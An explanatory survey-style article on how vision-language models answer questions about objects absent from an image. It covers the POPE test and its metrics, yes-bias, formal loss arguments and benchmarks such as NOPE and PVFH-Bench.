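# Negative and nonexistent-object instructions in visual instruction tuning data

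## Background: questions about things that are not in the image

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. Its user supplies a picture and an instruction, and the instruction usually assumes something about the picture. Sometimes the assumption is false. Take a photograph of a woman reading on a park bench, with no dog anywhere in the frame, and three instructions about a dog:

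| Instruction | Invented answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Yes, there is a dog next to the bench. | No. |
| What colour is the dog? | The dog is brown. | There is no dog in the picture. |
| Describe the dog's collar. | It is a red leather collar with a metal tag. | There is no dog in the picture, so there is no collar to describe. |

All three are *negative instructions* because each asks about or assumes something false about the image, so the correct answer denies or corrects it. A *positive instruction* makes only true assumptions about the image. The second and third examples are also *false-premise questions*, because they presuppose the dog instead of asking whether it is there. A model that accepts the premise has to make up a colour or a collar, and a model that answers the first question correctly may still get the third wrong.

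*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a training set with negative instructions. It includes a real example in which models of that year described a dog playing with a ball in an image that had no dog. Researchers call the made-up dog an object hallucination.

### How the models work

Most models of this kind have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its visual features. A connector converts those vectors into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then takes the converted vectors and the instruction as one input and generates the answer. In MiniGPT4, one of two open models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned, the encoder is a vision transformer, the connector is a module named Q-Former plus one linear layer, and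 the language model is Vicuna. The other, mPLUG-Owl, uses a "visual abstractor" as its connector, which condenses the visual features using a set of learned tokens. Neither design has a separate part that checks whether an object named in the instruction is in the picture, so any checking has to be learned in training.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes that training as usually having three steps. Developers first train the image encoder on images and the language model on text, separately. They then align the two on pairs of images and captions, until the language model can produce a fitting caption for a picture. Finally, in *visual instruction tuning*, they fine-tune the model on triples of image, instruction and desired answer. This step doesn't have to update the whole model. Liu and colleagues updated only the linear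 layer of MiniGPT4, whereas the developers of LLaVA, another open model of 2023, trained both the connector and the language model.

Instruction tuning makes a captioning model useful for questions and requests. It also teaches the model what kind of reply to give, and a dataset with only positive instructions contains no examples of replies saying that something is not in the image.

### The POPE test

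The standard test for the first of the three dog questions is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. Before POPE, researchers mostly had the model write a caption and counted the objects in it that were not in the image. The results varied a lot with the wording of the request. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a short caption", 10.5% of the objects it mentioned were hallucinated; when they asked for "a brief description", 18.8% were.

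POPE replaces the caption with yes/no questions from one template, "Is there a … in the image?". Li and colleagues drew 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which annotators had marked objects of 80 classes, and wrote six questions for each. Three name an object that is present and three name one that is absent, so half of the 3,000 questions have the answer yes. The absent objects come from one of three sampling rules, and each rule gives its own version of the test:

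- *Random*: any object that the image lacks.
- *Popular*: the three objects that are most frequent in the whole collection among those the image lacks.
- *Adversarial*: the three absent objects that most often occur together with the objects that are present. If a desk has a laptop and a keyboard on it but no mouse, the mouse is a likely pick.

The adversarial rule produces what later work calls *hard negatives*, negative instructions about something that is plausible in the scene but absent, which the model is likely to say is there. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the original experiment, scored 88.7% on the random version, 81.4% on the popular version and 74.4% on the adversarial version. Its score on present objects hardly changed (93.9%, 93.9% and 93.3%), so nearly all of the drop came from absent objects, where its scores, calculated from the published figures, were about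 84%, 69% and 55%.

To check whether the yes/no answers reflect what a model would write unprompted, Li and colleagues compared them with captions from the two models that had a fairly even mix of yes and no. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for which it had answered no, and MiniGPT4's mentioned five of 1,445. This is good evidence for the test, at least for models that sometimes answer no. Their evidence that POPE is robust to rewording is weaker. LLaVA's F1 scores stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 across four phrasings, but it answered yes to nearly everything, and such a model gets about the same F1 however the question is worded.

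### Scores, and the model that always answers yes

To see why, it helps to have the definitions. Let TP be the number of correct yes answers, FP the wrong yes answers, TN the correct no answers and FN the wrong no answers. Then:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN), the share of all questions answered correctly.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of yes answers that are correct.
- Positive accuracy = TP / (TP + FN), the share of correct answers on positive instructions. On POPE this is the same number as recall.
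- Negative accuracy = TN / (TN + FP), the share of correct answers on negative instructions.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- Yes ratio = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN), the share of questions to which the model answers yes.

(The text of the POPE paper describes recall as the score on questions whose answer is no. Its figures only fit the usual definition, which is the one above.)

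A model that answers yes to all 3,000 questions gets 1,500 right and 1,500 wrong, so its accuracy is 0.50. Its precision is also 0.50, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 1 / 1.50, or 0.67. Its negative accuracy is 0. On a leaderboard sorted by F1, this model would beat a coin flip, which gets 0.50, even though it ignores the image.

Some 2023 models answered yes to almost every question. Liu and colleagues measured LLaVA-13B at an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.66 on all three versions of POPE. Together, these figures imply that the model answered no to only a few per cent of the questions. Li and colleagues reported slightly better results for LLaVA, with a yes ratio between 95% and 99%. In their runs, MultiModal-GPT matched the always-yes model to two decimal places on the popular and adversarial versions. The table compares Li and colleagues' adversarial results with the two imaginary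 models, with negative accuracy calculated from their other figures.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Yes ratio | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.55 |

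These scores are old, but the pattern they show is still called *yes-bias*, the tendency to answer yes more often than the images warrant. On a balanced test, its plainest sign is a yes ratio well above one half. The opposite failure is *reflexive denial*, answering no or declining because of the question's wording or a learned habit rather than the image. A model that always answers no has an accuracy of 0.50 on a balanced test, the same as one that always answers yes, but with positive and negative accuracy swapped. Telling a repaired model from one that has replaced yes-bias with reflexive denial therefore requires reporting the two accuracies separately.

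Some of POPE's reference answers are wrong because they rely on incorrect MSCOCO labels. *RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated the images, found that the errors were unevenly spread over POPE's three versions, and reported that the ranking of models shifted under the corrected labels. The effect is now large for strong systems. *SpecLook* (2026) still uses POPE to test a system that decides where in an image to look. It lists 234 answers that the system gave after a single view and that are wrong under the original labels. Under the *RePOPE* labels, 137 of these are right and another 41 belong to questions too ambiguous to keep, which leaves 56 real errors. In training data, the same labelling gaps produce *mislabelled negatives*, examples that teach the model that an object is absent when it is in the image.

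### Work before 2023

The always-yes problem predates current vision-language models. It had appeared in research on visual question answering (VQA) by 2015, when Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Yin and Yang* that answering yes to every yes/no question in the main VQA dataset got 68% of them right. For questions that begin "Do you see a", Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) put the figure at 87% in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. Both groups tried to fix the data by pairing images that gave different answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues had crowd workers alter a clipart scene until the answer flipped. Goyal and colleagues used photographs: a worker saw a question, its image and 24 similar images, and picked one for which the answer was different. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, and a model that ignores the image must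 get at least one of each matched pair wrong. The winning model of the 2016 VQA challenge dropped from 60.4% on the old questions to 54.2% on the balanced ones. But the workers could only pick images in which the question still made sense, so "What is the woman doing?" required an image with a woman in it. VQA v2 therefore balanced questions like "Is there a dog?", but its rules excluded asking "What colour is the dog?" about a picture without one.

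Real users do not follow that rule. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced VizWiz, a dataset of over 31,000 questions that blind people asked aloud about photographs they had taken with their phones. Crowd workers judged 28.63% of the questions unanswerable. Three models trained on VQA v2 scored 0.06 to 0.07 on the unanswerable questions, and 0.77 to 0.78 after fine-tuning on VizWiz. So models do learn to decline if the training data contain cases where declining is correct. However, a classifier given only the image predicted unanswerability with an average precision of 64, against 71.7 for one given both the image and the question. Much of the signal was presumably blur and bad framing, which a model can detect without checking for any particular object.

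Davis (2021) later separated these cases in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, which lists thirteen kinds of unanswerable visual question. If a detail is hidden or too small, the best answer is that one cannot tell. If the question has a false premise, such as asking the colour of a horse that is not there, it is better to deny the premise and, where possible, clear up the confusion, for example by explaining that the shoes in an image are black sandals, not boots.

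Ray, Christie and colleagues (2016), in *Question Relevance in VQA*, were the first to study false premises in VQA. They paired images with random questions and had three workers judge whether each question applied to its image. Of the 10,793 resulting pairs, 79% had a false premise. Their best detectors compared the question with a caption or question that another model had generated for the image, and scored about 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. They suggested that a future system reply "There is no woman" when asked "What is the woman wearing?" about a picture of a cat. Random pairing produces easy negatives, though, because the image often has nothing to do with the question.

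In *The Promise of Premise*, Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues (2017) took questions about images and searched for the most similar image in which exactly one of the question's premises is false. For example, they paired a question about the colour of a fork with a picture of a meal with an orange fork beside it, and with a picture of a similar meal with chopsticks. They collected 53,911 such cases, on which their best detector scored 75.3%, where chance is 50%. In *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, Kafle and Kanan (2017) included 366,654 "absurd" questions about absent objects in a dataset of 1.65 million questions, with "Does Not Apply" as the correct answer. The same wording could be a genuine question for one image and an absurd one for another.

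Mahendru and colleagues also used premises to make extra training data for ordinary VQA models. They turned the true premises of existing questions into simple new questions, such as "Is there a man?". Of the new questions, 387,941 had the answer "yes" and none had the answer "no".

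## Why training only on present objects produces agreement

A model can answer Mahendru and colleagues' extra yes/no questions correctly without the image. Most visual instruction data are less one-sided, but a similar problem arises when every training question is about something visible.

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower its average loss, where the loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the desired answer. Suppose the question "What colour is the dog?" only ever comes with a picture of a dog. The model then lowers its loss by using the image to choose among colours. Checking first that there is a dog would not lower the loss further, because there always is one. When a user later asks the question about the photograph of the woman on the bench, which has no dog in it, no training example has covered that combination. Every similar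 question in the instruction data had a colour as its answer, so the wording makes a colour likely.

This argument shows that training on positive instructions doesn't prevent agreement. Experiments would have to test whether such training also causes agreement in models that would otherwise have denied the premise.

### The formal version

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a mathematical version of the argument. Their subject is *mirage*, where a model receives a blank or unrelated image and answers as if it were the right one. Let Q be a question, V its image and A the desired answer, drawn together from the training distribution D. A model with weights θ gives answer a the probability p_θ(a | q, v), and its average loss over D is

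L(θ) = E_D[−log p_θ(A | Q, V)].

The conditional entropy H(A | Q) measures how uncertain the answer A is given only the question Q. H(A | Q, V) measures the uncertainty that remains given both the question and the image V. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q), which measures the information the image adds about the answer.

Proposition 1 compares two models. One, θ*, has the lowest possible loss. The other, θ_text, has the lowest loss among models whose answers do not change with the image. Then

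L(θ_text) − L(θ*) = I(A; V | Q).

A model minimises its loss by giving each answer its true probability given the inputs it uses. The minimum loss is H(A | Q) with the question alone and H(A | Q, V) with the question and image. Adding the image therefore lowers the minimum loss by H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V), which equals I(A; V | Q).

Suppose the image always settles the answer to "Is there a dog?", so that H(A | Q, V) is zero. If the training data contain only positive instructions, the answer is always yes, so H(A | Q) is also zero and a model can ignore the image without increasing its loss. If 10% of the answers are no, ignoring the image adds at least 0.33 nats (units based on natural logarithms) to the average loss per question. If half are no, it adds at least 0.69.

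The colour question is different because dogs vary in colour. I(A; V | Q) is therefore well above zero even in positive-only data, and a model that ignores the image has a higher training loss. Proposition 1 can therefore explain a wrong yes to "Is there a dog?", but not an invented colour from a model that uses the image.

Proposition 2 can. It states that L(θ) does not depend on p_θ(· | q, v) when the image is missing or is not one that the question is about, since D contains no such inputs. Two models that agree on everything in D have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Ahmed and colleagues then add an assumption about how the model fills the gap, namely by averaging over the images that usually accompany the question:

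p_θ(a | q, ∅) = ∫ p_θ(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p_θ(a | q, v*).

Here ∅ stands for a missing image, p̂(v | q) is a learned estimate of which images go with question q, and v* is the most likely of those images. The approximation holds if p̂ is concentrated around v*. So a model asked for the dog's colour without a picture would answer as if it had been shown a typical picture of a dog.

Both propositions concern missing or wrong images, and Ahmed and colleagues explicitly separate mirage from the invention of objects within a suitable picture, so applying the propositions to absent objects is an extension. The first half of Proposition 2 still applies, because if the data contain only positive instructions, a question about a dog paired with a photograph without one lies outside D, just as a blank image does. The averaging assumption applies less well, because the model now has a real photograph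 containing evidence that there is no dog.

Neither proposition shows that training produces a model that ignores the image, as Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge about the first. They report that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on valid images alone raised its mirage rate from 45% to 96%, which suggests that positive-only training can make the problem worse. But instructing the original model to answer directly also raised the rate to 90%, so some of the increase may come from learning to answer tersely.

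### Which absent objects models name

If models fall back on what is likely, the objects they invent should mostly be common ones. Li and colleagues tested this in the 2023 POPE paper. They had four models caption MSCOCO images and counted how often each of the 80 object classes appeared in a caption but not in the image. For each image, they calculated the share of invented objects that belonged to the most frequent classes in MSCOCO, then averaged these shares. They repeated the calculation for images with a dining table, using the classes that most often appear with one.

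| Model | 10 most frequent classes | 30 most frequent classes | 10 most frequent with a dining table | 30 most frequent with a dining table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 55% | 75% | 66% | 83% |
| LLaVA | 46% | 68% | 56% | 86% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 42% | 67% | 57% | 90% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 46% | 72% | 56% | 91% |
| Even spread over all classes | 13% | 38% | 13% | 38% |

The last row is a simple calculation added for comparison. The ten most frequent classes account for three to four times as many invented objects as they would if the inventions were spread evenly across classes, and the ten classes that usually appear with a dining table account for more than four times as many.

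The result is a correlation, and it has other possible explanations. Li and colleagues used object counts in MSCOCO as a stand-in for counts in the instruction data, most of which came from MSCOCO images. Objects that are common there are presumably also common in the captions and text from earlier training stages. Some of the "invented" chairs next to dining tables may also be real chairs that the annotators missed. Most importantly, the analysis shows which objects a model invents, but it can't show whether a lack of negative instructions is responsible, because a preference for common objects would look the same either way.

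Li and colleagues had a further reason to suspect instruction tuning. Given the same request for a short caption, LLaVA mentioned an object not in the image in 32.7% of its captions, OSCAR (an older and smaller captioning model) in 13.0%, and InstructBLIP in 3.7%. Li and colleagues suggested that InstructBLIP did better because it learned from short instructions in public datasets, while most of the others learned from long ones that a text-only language model had written and that may themselves describe things not in the image. If so, part of the problem is false statements in the positive data, which negative instructions would not remove. The comparison is rough, though, because InstructBLIP's captions averaged 8.5 words and LLaVA's 64.3, and longer captions have more room for mistakes.

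### Training on questions whose target always exists

Shen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Describe, Don't Ask*, offer evidence closer to the claim about premises. They trained Qwen3.5 models to see small details. In the methods they started from, a model answers a question about a region of an image, and a copy of the model that sees a zoomed-in crop of the region corrects the answer word by word. The 6,241 training questions all ask about an object that is in the region. Shen and colleagues kept the images and regions but replaced the questions with general requests that don't name an object and so can't presuppose one, such as to describe the region or transcribe any visible text.

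Shen and colleagues then asked the trained models about a bicycle in a picture of a scooter, a dog in a picture of a dog figurine, and oranges in a picture of a bowl of strawberries. Three models trained on the training questions accepted the premise and described the missing object. The model trained on descriptions named what was there and rejected the question. One of the three, VAD, used the same loss as the description-trained model, so the choice of loss can't explain the difference. They conclude that training on questions whose target always exists conditions a model to accept premises.

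The evidence consists of selected examples, without measurements of how often any of the models, or Qwen3.5-9B before training, accepted a question's premise. Practice in describing may also have taught the model to begin by naming what it sees, which would separately help it with these questions. If the effect holds up in a larger test, developers could reduce agreement by using fewer questions that assume an object is present, without adding negative instructions.

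### Noticing an absence and reporting it

A model might also agree because it doesn't notice that the object is missing. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to POPE by four of the same authors, tested this on 500 images from the MSCOCO training set, which many models have seen in training. One object in each image was covered with a black patch. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered yes for 95.4% of the original images but correctly answered no for only 49.0% of the masked ones. A larger language model doesn't solve the problem, since among the Qwen2-VL models the score on masked images fell with size, from 94.2% at 2 billion parameters to 64.2% at 72 billion.

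Linear probes can test whether the model's internal vectors encode an object's absence. These simple classifiers take the vectors as input and predict whether the object is present. The probes were trained on ordinary images, so they could not learn that a black patch means "absent". On the masked images, their accuracy was about 95% or more at every stage, compared with 80.8% for the model's own yes/no probabilities.

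That gap is good evidence that a model can contain the information and still answer yes. Li and colleagues go further in their 2025 paper and place the fault in the output layer, which converts the final internal vector into probabilities for the next word. They found that in a picture with a remote control, this layer gave the absent "TV" and "laptop" higher scores than other absent objects. The location of the fault is less certain than the gap because their probes average over many positions in the input, while the output layer receives only the vector at the last position. The information could also be lost before it reaches that position.

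This result helps the data explanation. If the model already represents an object's absence, training only has to connect that representation to the word "no", and positive-only data contain no examples that would do so.

### Attention to the system prompt

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, propose a different cause. A language model processes its input in layers. Each layer divides a fixed amount of attention among the parts of the input, and this division determines how much each part contributes. The input consists of a system part (a start marker and general instructions that come before the image), the image and the user's question. Earlier studies found that the system part often receives over 70% of the attention, although it contains no information about the image. Chan and colleagues argue that this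 leaves too little for the image and the question.

They tested the idea on LLaVA-1.5 7B by setting attention to the system part of the input to zero in the last eight of its 32 layers and redistributing it to the image and question in proportion to the attention each already received. On HallusionBench, a test with optical illusions and reasoning questions, the share of yes answers fell from 89.8% to 59.6% (the correct share is 42.2%), and accuracy rose from 45.6% to 53.3%. Removing the attention without redistributing it changed little. Accuracy was 58.0% when all of it went to the question and 51.5% when all of it went to the image. This is evidence against the common view that models answer yes only because they attend too little to the image.

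The effect on POPE is less encouraging. The published accuracies and yes ratios allow one to calculate positive and negative accuracy:

| POPE version | Accuracy before → after | Positive accuracy before → after | Negative accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.4% → 88.7% | 90% → 81% | 91% → 97% |
| Popular | 88.0% → 87.8% | 90% → 81% | 86% → 95% |
| Adversarial | 82.2% → 85.1% | 90% → 81% | 74% → 90% |

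After the change, the model denies about one in five objects that are present, up from one in ten. Its overall score improves only on the adversarial version, where it had been saying yes too often. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the finer detail that adversarial questions require. A general shift towards "no" would produce the same pattern, and would also raise scores on tests where the model initially answers yes 90% of the time.

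The finding also doesn't extend far beyond this model. Gains were inconsistent on the 13-billion-parameter version and never exceeded 0.5% on Qwen2-VL-7B. The imbalance persisted on LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which has better fine-tuning data and higher image resolution, so better data in general do not remove it. But Chan and colleagues themselves describe the model's reliance on coarse information as a "learnt default". Their account describes the mechanism that produces the yes, while the data explanation addresses why training left that mechanism in place, so both could be right.

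### Understanding the word "not"

Some vision-language systems fail at negation more literally. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, matches text to images and does not write answers. Its image encoder and text encoder are trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) had CLIP choose the right caption for an image from four options. On one image collection, CLIP scored 82% when the right caption described what was present and 3% when it described what was absent. Its text vectors for "a dog" and "no dog" were nearly the same.

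Alhamoud and colleagues blame training captions that contain no explicit negation, and their experiment supports this. They fine-tuned CLIP on about 10 million images with new captions mentioning objects that an object detector had confirmed were absent. Accuracy on MSCOCO images rose from 39.2% to 47.3%, and to 54.4% when they added multiple-choice training. Fine-tuning on the same images with their original captions lowered accuracy to 34.7%, so the gain came from the negated captions rather than the extra training.

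CLIP's poor understanding of "no" can't explain why LLaVA answers yes to "Is there a dog?" when there isn't one. The question contains no negation, and CLIP doesn't process it. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder but leaves the question to a separate language model. To answer correctly, LLaVA has to notice that there is no dog and say so. A model could understand the sentence "There is no dog" and still fail to say it when the image has no dog.

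The CLIP work shows that a model trained on negative data can learn to recognise negation without keeping track of what is absent. ConCLIP, an earlier variant trained on negated captions from a fixed template, learned to separate negated captions from positive ones but gave all the negated ones nearly the same vector, regardless of which object they described as absent.

### What negative instructions should fix

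The accounts lead to different expectations about adding negative instructions to the training data:

| Cause of the agreement | Expected effect of negative instructions |
|---|---|
| The data never show a denial | Large, for the kinds of question that the new examples cover |
| The output layer favours common objects | Large even if developers update few weights, since the model already represents the absence |
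| Attention goes to the system prompt | Lasting only if training also changes how the model uses its attention |
| The image encoder misses the object or its absence | Small, and mostly a general shift towards "no" |
| The model misreads the word "not" | Better handling of negated text, with little change on "Is there a dog?" |

The evidence fits the first two best. The limit in the first row matters in practice because Proposition 2 applies again to whatever the new examples leave out. Training on negative versions of "Is there a dog?" doesn't determine how a model answers "What colour is the dog?". Ahmed and colleagues found that a model trained on Liu and colleagues' negative instructions still had a mirage rate of 74% on blank and wrong images.

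Proposition 1 also implies that the examples must be written so that the question alone does not predict the answer. Suppose that every training question about a dog has the answer yes and every question about a giraffe has the answer no. Even if half of the answers are negative, I(A; V | Q) is zero, and a model can reach the lowest possible loss by memorising which animals get the answer no. To make the image necessary, developers can pair images as in VQA v2, so that the same question has the answer yes for one image and no for the other.

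## Kinds of negative instruction and their difficulty

Pairing images removes one shortcut, but the negative examples also have to resemble the false instructions that users give. False instructions differ in what is false and in whether they ask about the false thing or assume it is true. Suppose the woman on the park bench is alone, wears a green coat and has the Eiffel Tower behind her. The table gives negative instructions of each kind for this photograph.

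| What is false | Yes/no question | Presupposing question | Command | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Is there a dog? | What colour is the dog? | Describe the dog's collar. | There is no dog. |
| Attribute | Is her coat red? | How many buttons does her red coat have? | Describe her red coat. | Her coat is green. |
| Relation or action | Is she standing behind the bench? | Why is she standing behind the bench? | Describe her posture as she stands behind the bench. | She is sitting on the bench. |
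| Count | Are there two women? | Which of the two women is older? | Compare the two women's coats. | There is only one woman. |
| Outside knowledge | Is this London? | Which London park is this? | Name the London park in the picture. | That is the Eiffel Tower, so this is Paris. |

Commands like these presuppose as much as the presupposing questions do, and they often call for longer answers, which leave more room for invented detail. The London examples require both clear perception of the picture and knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is.

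The categories overlap, and researchers define them differently. For instance, an instruction that mentions a second woman when the image shows only one has both a wrong count and an absent object. *MMOOC* (2026), a benchmark that includes false-premise questions, classes "What color is the man's hat?" as a false attribute when the man is bareheaded, although one could equally call the hat an absent object. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) has thirteen categories, including written text, emotional state and the relation of parts to wholes. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), which repeats a false premise over several turns of conversation, has only three: identity, attribute and location. Its identity premises give a visible thing the wrong name, so they fall somewhere between an absent object and a wrong attribute. Scores for "objects" or "attributes" from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

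### Scores by what is false

Liu and colleagues divided their negative instructions into nonexistent objects, wrong attributes of real objects, and altered knowledge, such as a changed name, event or date. The "nonexistent object" group is broader than its name, because their prompt to GPT-4 also asked for nonexistent activities, attributes and interactions. They drew 1,000 positive and negative instructions from their dataset as a test set and had GPT-4 score the models' answers for accuracy from 0 to 10:

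| Model | Nonexistent objects | Wrong attributes | Altered knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 2.09 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| MiniGPT4 | 3.72 | 2.57 | 2.30 |
| InstructBLIP | 5.50 | 2.18 | 2.38 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 4.20 | 2.46 | 2.57 |
| mPLUG-Owl, tuned on the new data | 8.90 | 6.50 | 6.25 |

Every model did best on nonexistent objects. The order of the other two groups varied by model, and the differences between them were small. Tuning raised mPLUG-Owl's score by about four points in each group but did not close the gap between the groups. However, the tuned model had an advantage over the others because GPT-4 had written both its training data and the test in the same way.

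### What the GPT-4 judge can see

Liu and colleagues call their scoring method GAVIE (GPT4-Assisted Visual Instruction Evaluation). Most of the images come from Visual Genome, a collection in which people outlined and described regions of each image, typically 21. GPT-4 receives these descriptions and the regions' coordinates instead of the image, along with the instruction and the model's answer. It gives one score for accuracy and another for relevance, meaning how directly the answer follows the instruction.

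Such a judge can't distinguish an absent object from one that nobody described. If the annotators overlooked a sparrow under the bench, a model that correctly mentions it may lose points and a model that denies it may gain them. GPT-4 also wrote the negative instructions from the same descriptions, so the same oversight could lead to a mislabelled negative in the training data and then to a higher score for a model that learned the error. This problem is more likely with attributes than with objects, because a description may mention a coat without its colour. Counts can be wrong for a different reason. Liu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 could take two descriptions of one woman for two women, and added a hint about overlapping regions to the prompt for writing instructions.

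For altered knowledge, the judge instead compares the answer with a reference answer. The scores for wrong attributes (6.50) and altered knowledge (6.25) therefore come from different procedures, so the difference between them means little.

The judge's scores are also noisy. Liu and colleagues ran the judge five times and reported standard deviations of around 2.4 points for most models. They also say that an answer's scores stay within one grade, such as 6 to 8 for "minor errors". Five scores within such a grade can't have a standard deviation much above 1, so the two statements conflict if the reported figure refers to repeated scores for the same answer. Averaging over many answers reduces the noise, so the gap of 2.4 points between objects and attributes is probably real. *Measuring the Measurers* (2024), which assessed GAVIE and several other hallucination tests, found that using a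 language model as judge made results slightly less repeatable.

Liu and colleagues also had three language-processing researchers rate answers to 40 instructions, and all three preferred the tuned model, as GPT-4 had. This agreement supports GPT-4's ranking of the models, but it doesn't test whether GPT-4 judges objects and attributes equally reliably.

### Why wrong attributes are harder

When an instruction mentions a dog that isn't in the image, little in the image matches the word. But if it mentions a woman in a red coat and her coat is green, most of the description fits, and the model has to find the coat, identify its colour and compare that with the instruction. A red handbag beside her would make this harder still, because "red" and "coat" would then both match something in the image, though on different objects. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation, contrasting a hot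 air balloon that is plainly not in the image with a woman who is there but isn't wearing the clothes described. They conclude that models need better image encoders.

The relevance scores suggest that poor visual perception is only part of the reason. InstructBLIP's relevance score fell from 7.22 on nonexistent objects to 2.73 on wrong attributes, and the other untuned models' scores fell too. A model that misjudges a colour can still respond directly to the instruction, so poor perception shouldn't lower relevance this much. The wrong-attribute instructions may have been harder to follow, or GPT-4 may have marked down relevance whenever an answer was inaccurate.

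Liu and colleagues also ran their models on MME, which uses human-written yes/no questions and no GPT-4 judge. Each image has one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. The score adds the percentage of questions answered correctly to the percentage of images with both answers correct, so the maximum is 200 and a model that always answers yes gets 50.

| Model | Existence | Colour | Count | Position |
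|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 120 | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| mPLUG-Owl, tuned | 165 | 165 | 112 | 87 |
| MiniGPT4 | 68 | 75 | 55 | 43 |
| MiniGPT4, tuned | 115 | 97 | 88 | 68 |

Before tuning, mPLUG-Owl did no better on counts and positions than a model that always answers yes, and barely better on colours. After tuning, it did as well on colours as on existence, but still much worse on counts and positions. Small differences are unreliable with only 60 questions in each part, and these results don't support a general rule that attributes are harder than objects. A short question about one colour may be fairly easy, while an open-ended instruction with several wrong details is hard. Improving on counts and positions seems to take more than practice at rejecting absent objects.

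### Why presupposing questions are different

"Is there a dog?" is directly about whether a dog is present, and "no" is one of the two expected answers. "What colour is the dog?" assumes that there is one, so if the image has no dog, any colour is a wrong answer. To answer well, the model has to detect the assumption, check it without being asked to, and then say that there is no dog instead of naming a colour.

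Liu and colleagues compared questions with declarative instructions, but their comparison doesn't test this difference, because their "questions" include both yes/no and presupposing ones and the scores also cover positive instructions. Their tuned model scored 6.61 on questions and 6.50 on declarative instructions, and the untuned models also did slightly better on questions. While checking the test set, they changed a command to observe a rainbow-coloured "Le Louvre" sign into a question about whether one can observe it, which removed the presupposition.

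*Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Lovenia, Dai and colleagues, 2024) presents an early large test of presupposing questions. Lovenia and colleagues had ChatGPT list objects that would suit an image but were not in its caption or labels, then paraphrase template questions about them, such as "What is the color of the…?" and "Who is holding the…?". This produced about 29,500 questions whose correct answer is "none", "nowhere", "no one" or a similar word. They tested ten models on half of these questions and on about 3,200 questions with the same kind of answer from older datasets.

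All ten models scored below 10% overall. The best, GIT, scored 9.5%, with 34.9% on the older questions and 4.0% on the new ones. Some of this failure is due to the scoring, which required an exact match. As Lovenia and colleagues acknowledge, a model that answers "There is no spoon in the picture" when the reference answer is "Nowhere" gets no credit. When they accepted any word from their list of negative answers, GIT's overall score rose to 17.9%, but full-sentence denials still counted as wrong. The results are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't show how often the models accepted the premise.

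When asked about absent objects, models fine-tuned for visual question answering did worst on questions about colour, location or neighbouring objects, and most did better on "how many" and "who" questions. Lovenia and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of answers to these last two question types in the training data. The form of the question may also matter. "Zero" is an ordinary answer to "How many dogs are there?", and "no one" is an ordinary answer to "Who is holding the umbrella?", but no colour word means that there is no dog. These models also did worse when the absent object was closely related to the scene.

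### PVFH-Bench

In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ask about the same absent object in both forms. They had Qwen3.5-Plus, a vision-language model, name a visible object and an absent object that looks like it for each of 258 MSCOCO photographs. In one photograph, a person on a bench is holding a newspaper, and the absent lookalike is a magazine. Each image comes with four questions. The averages below, calculated from the published scores, are for ten models without step-by-step reasoning.

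| Question | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, visible object | Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.2% |
| Yes/no, absent lookalike | Is the magazine in the image? | 76.0% |
| Presupposing, other absent object | Is the surfboard mainly in the upper half or the lower half? | 71.9% |
| Presupposing, absent lookalike | Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half? | 45.2% |

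Wang and colleagues call the failure on the last question *premise-induced visual fixation*, in which the model fixes on the real newspaper and treats it as the magazine. They compare it to the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus's 1975 finding that people asked a question that presupposed an object were more likely to report later having seen it.

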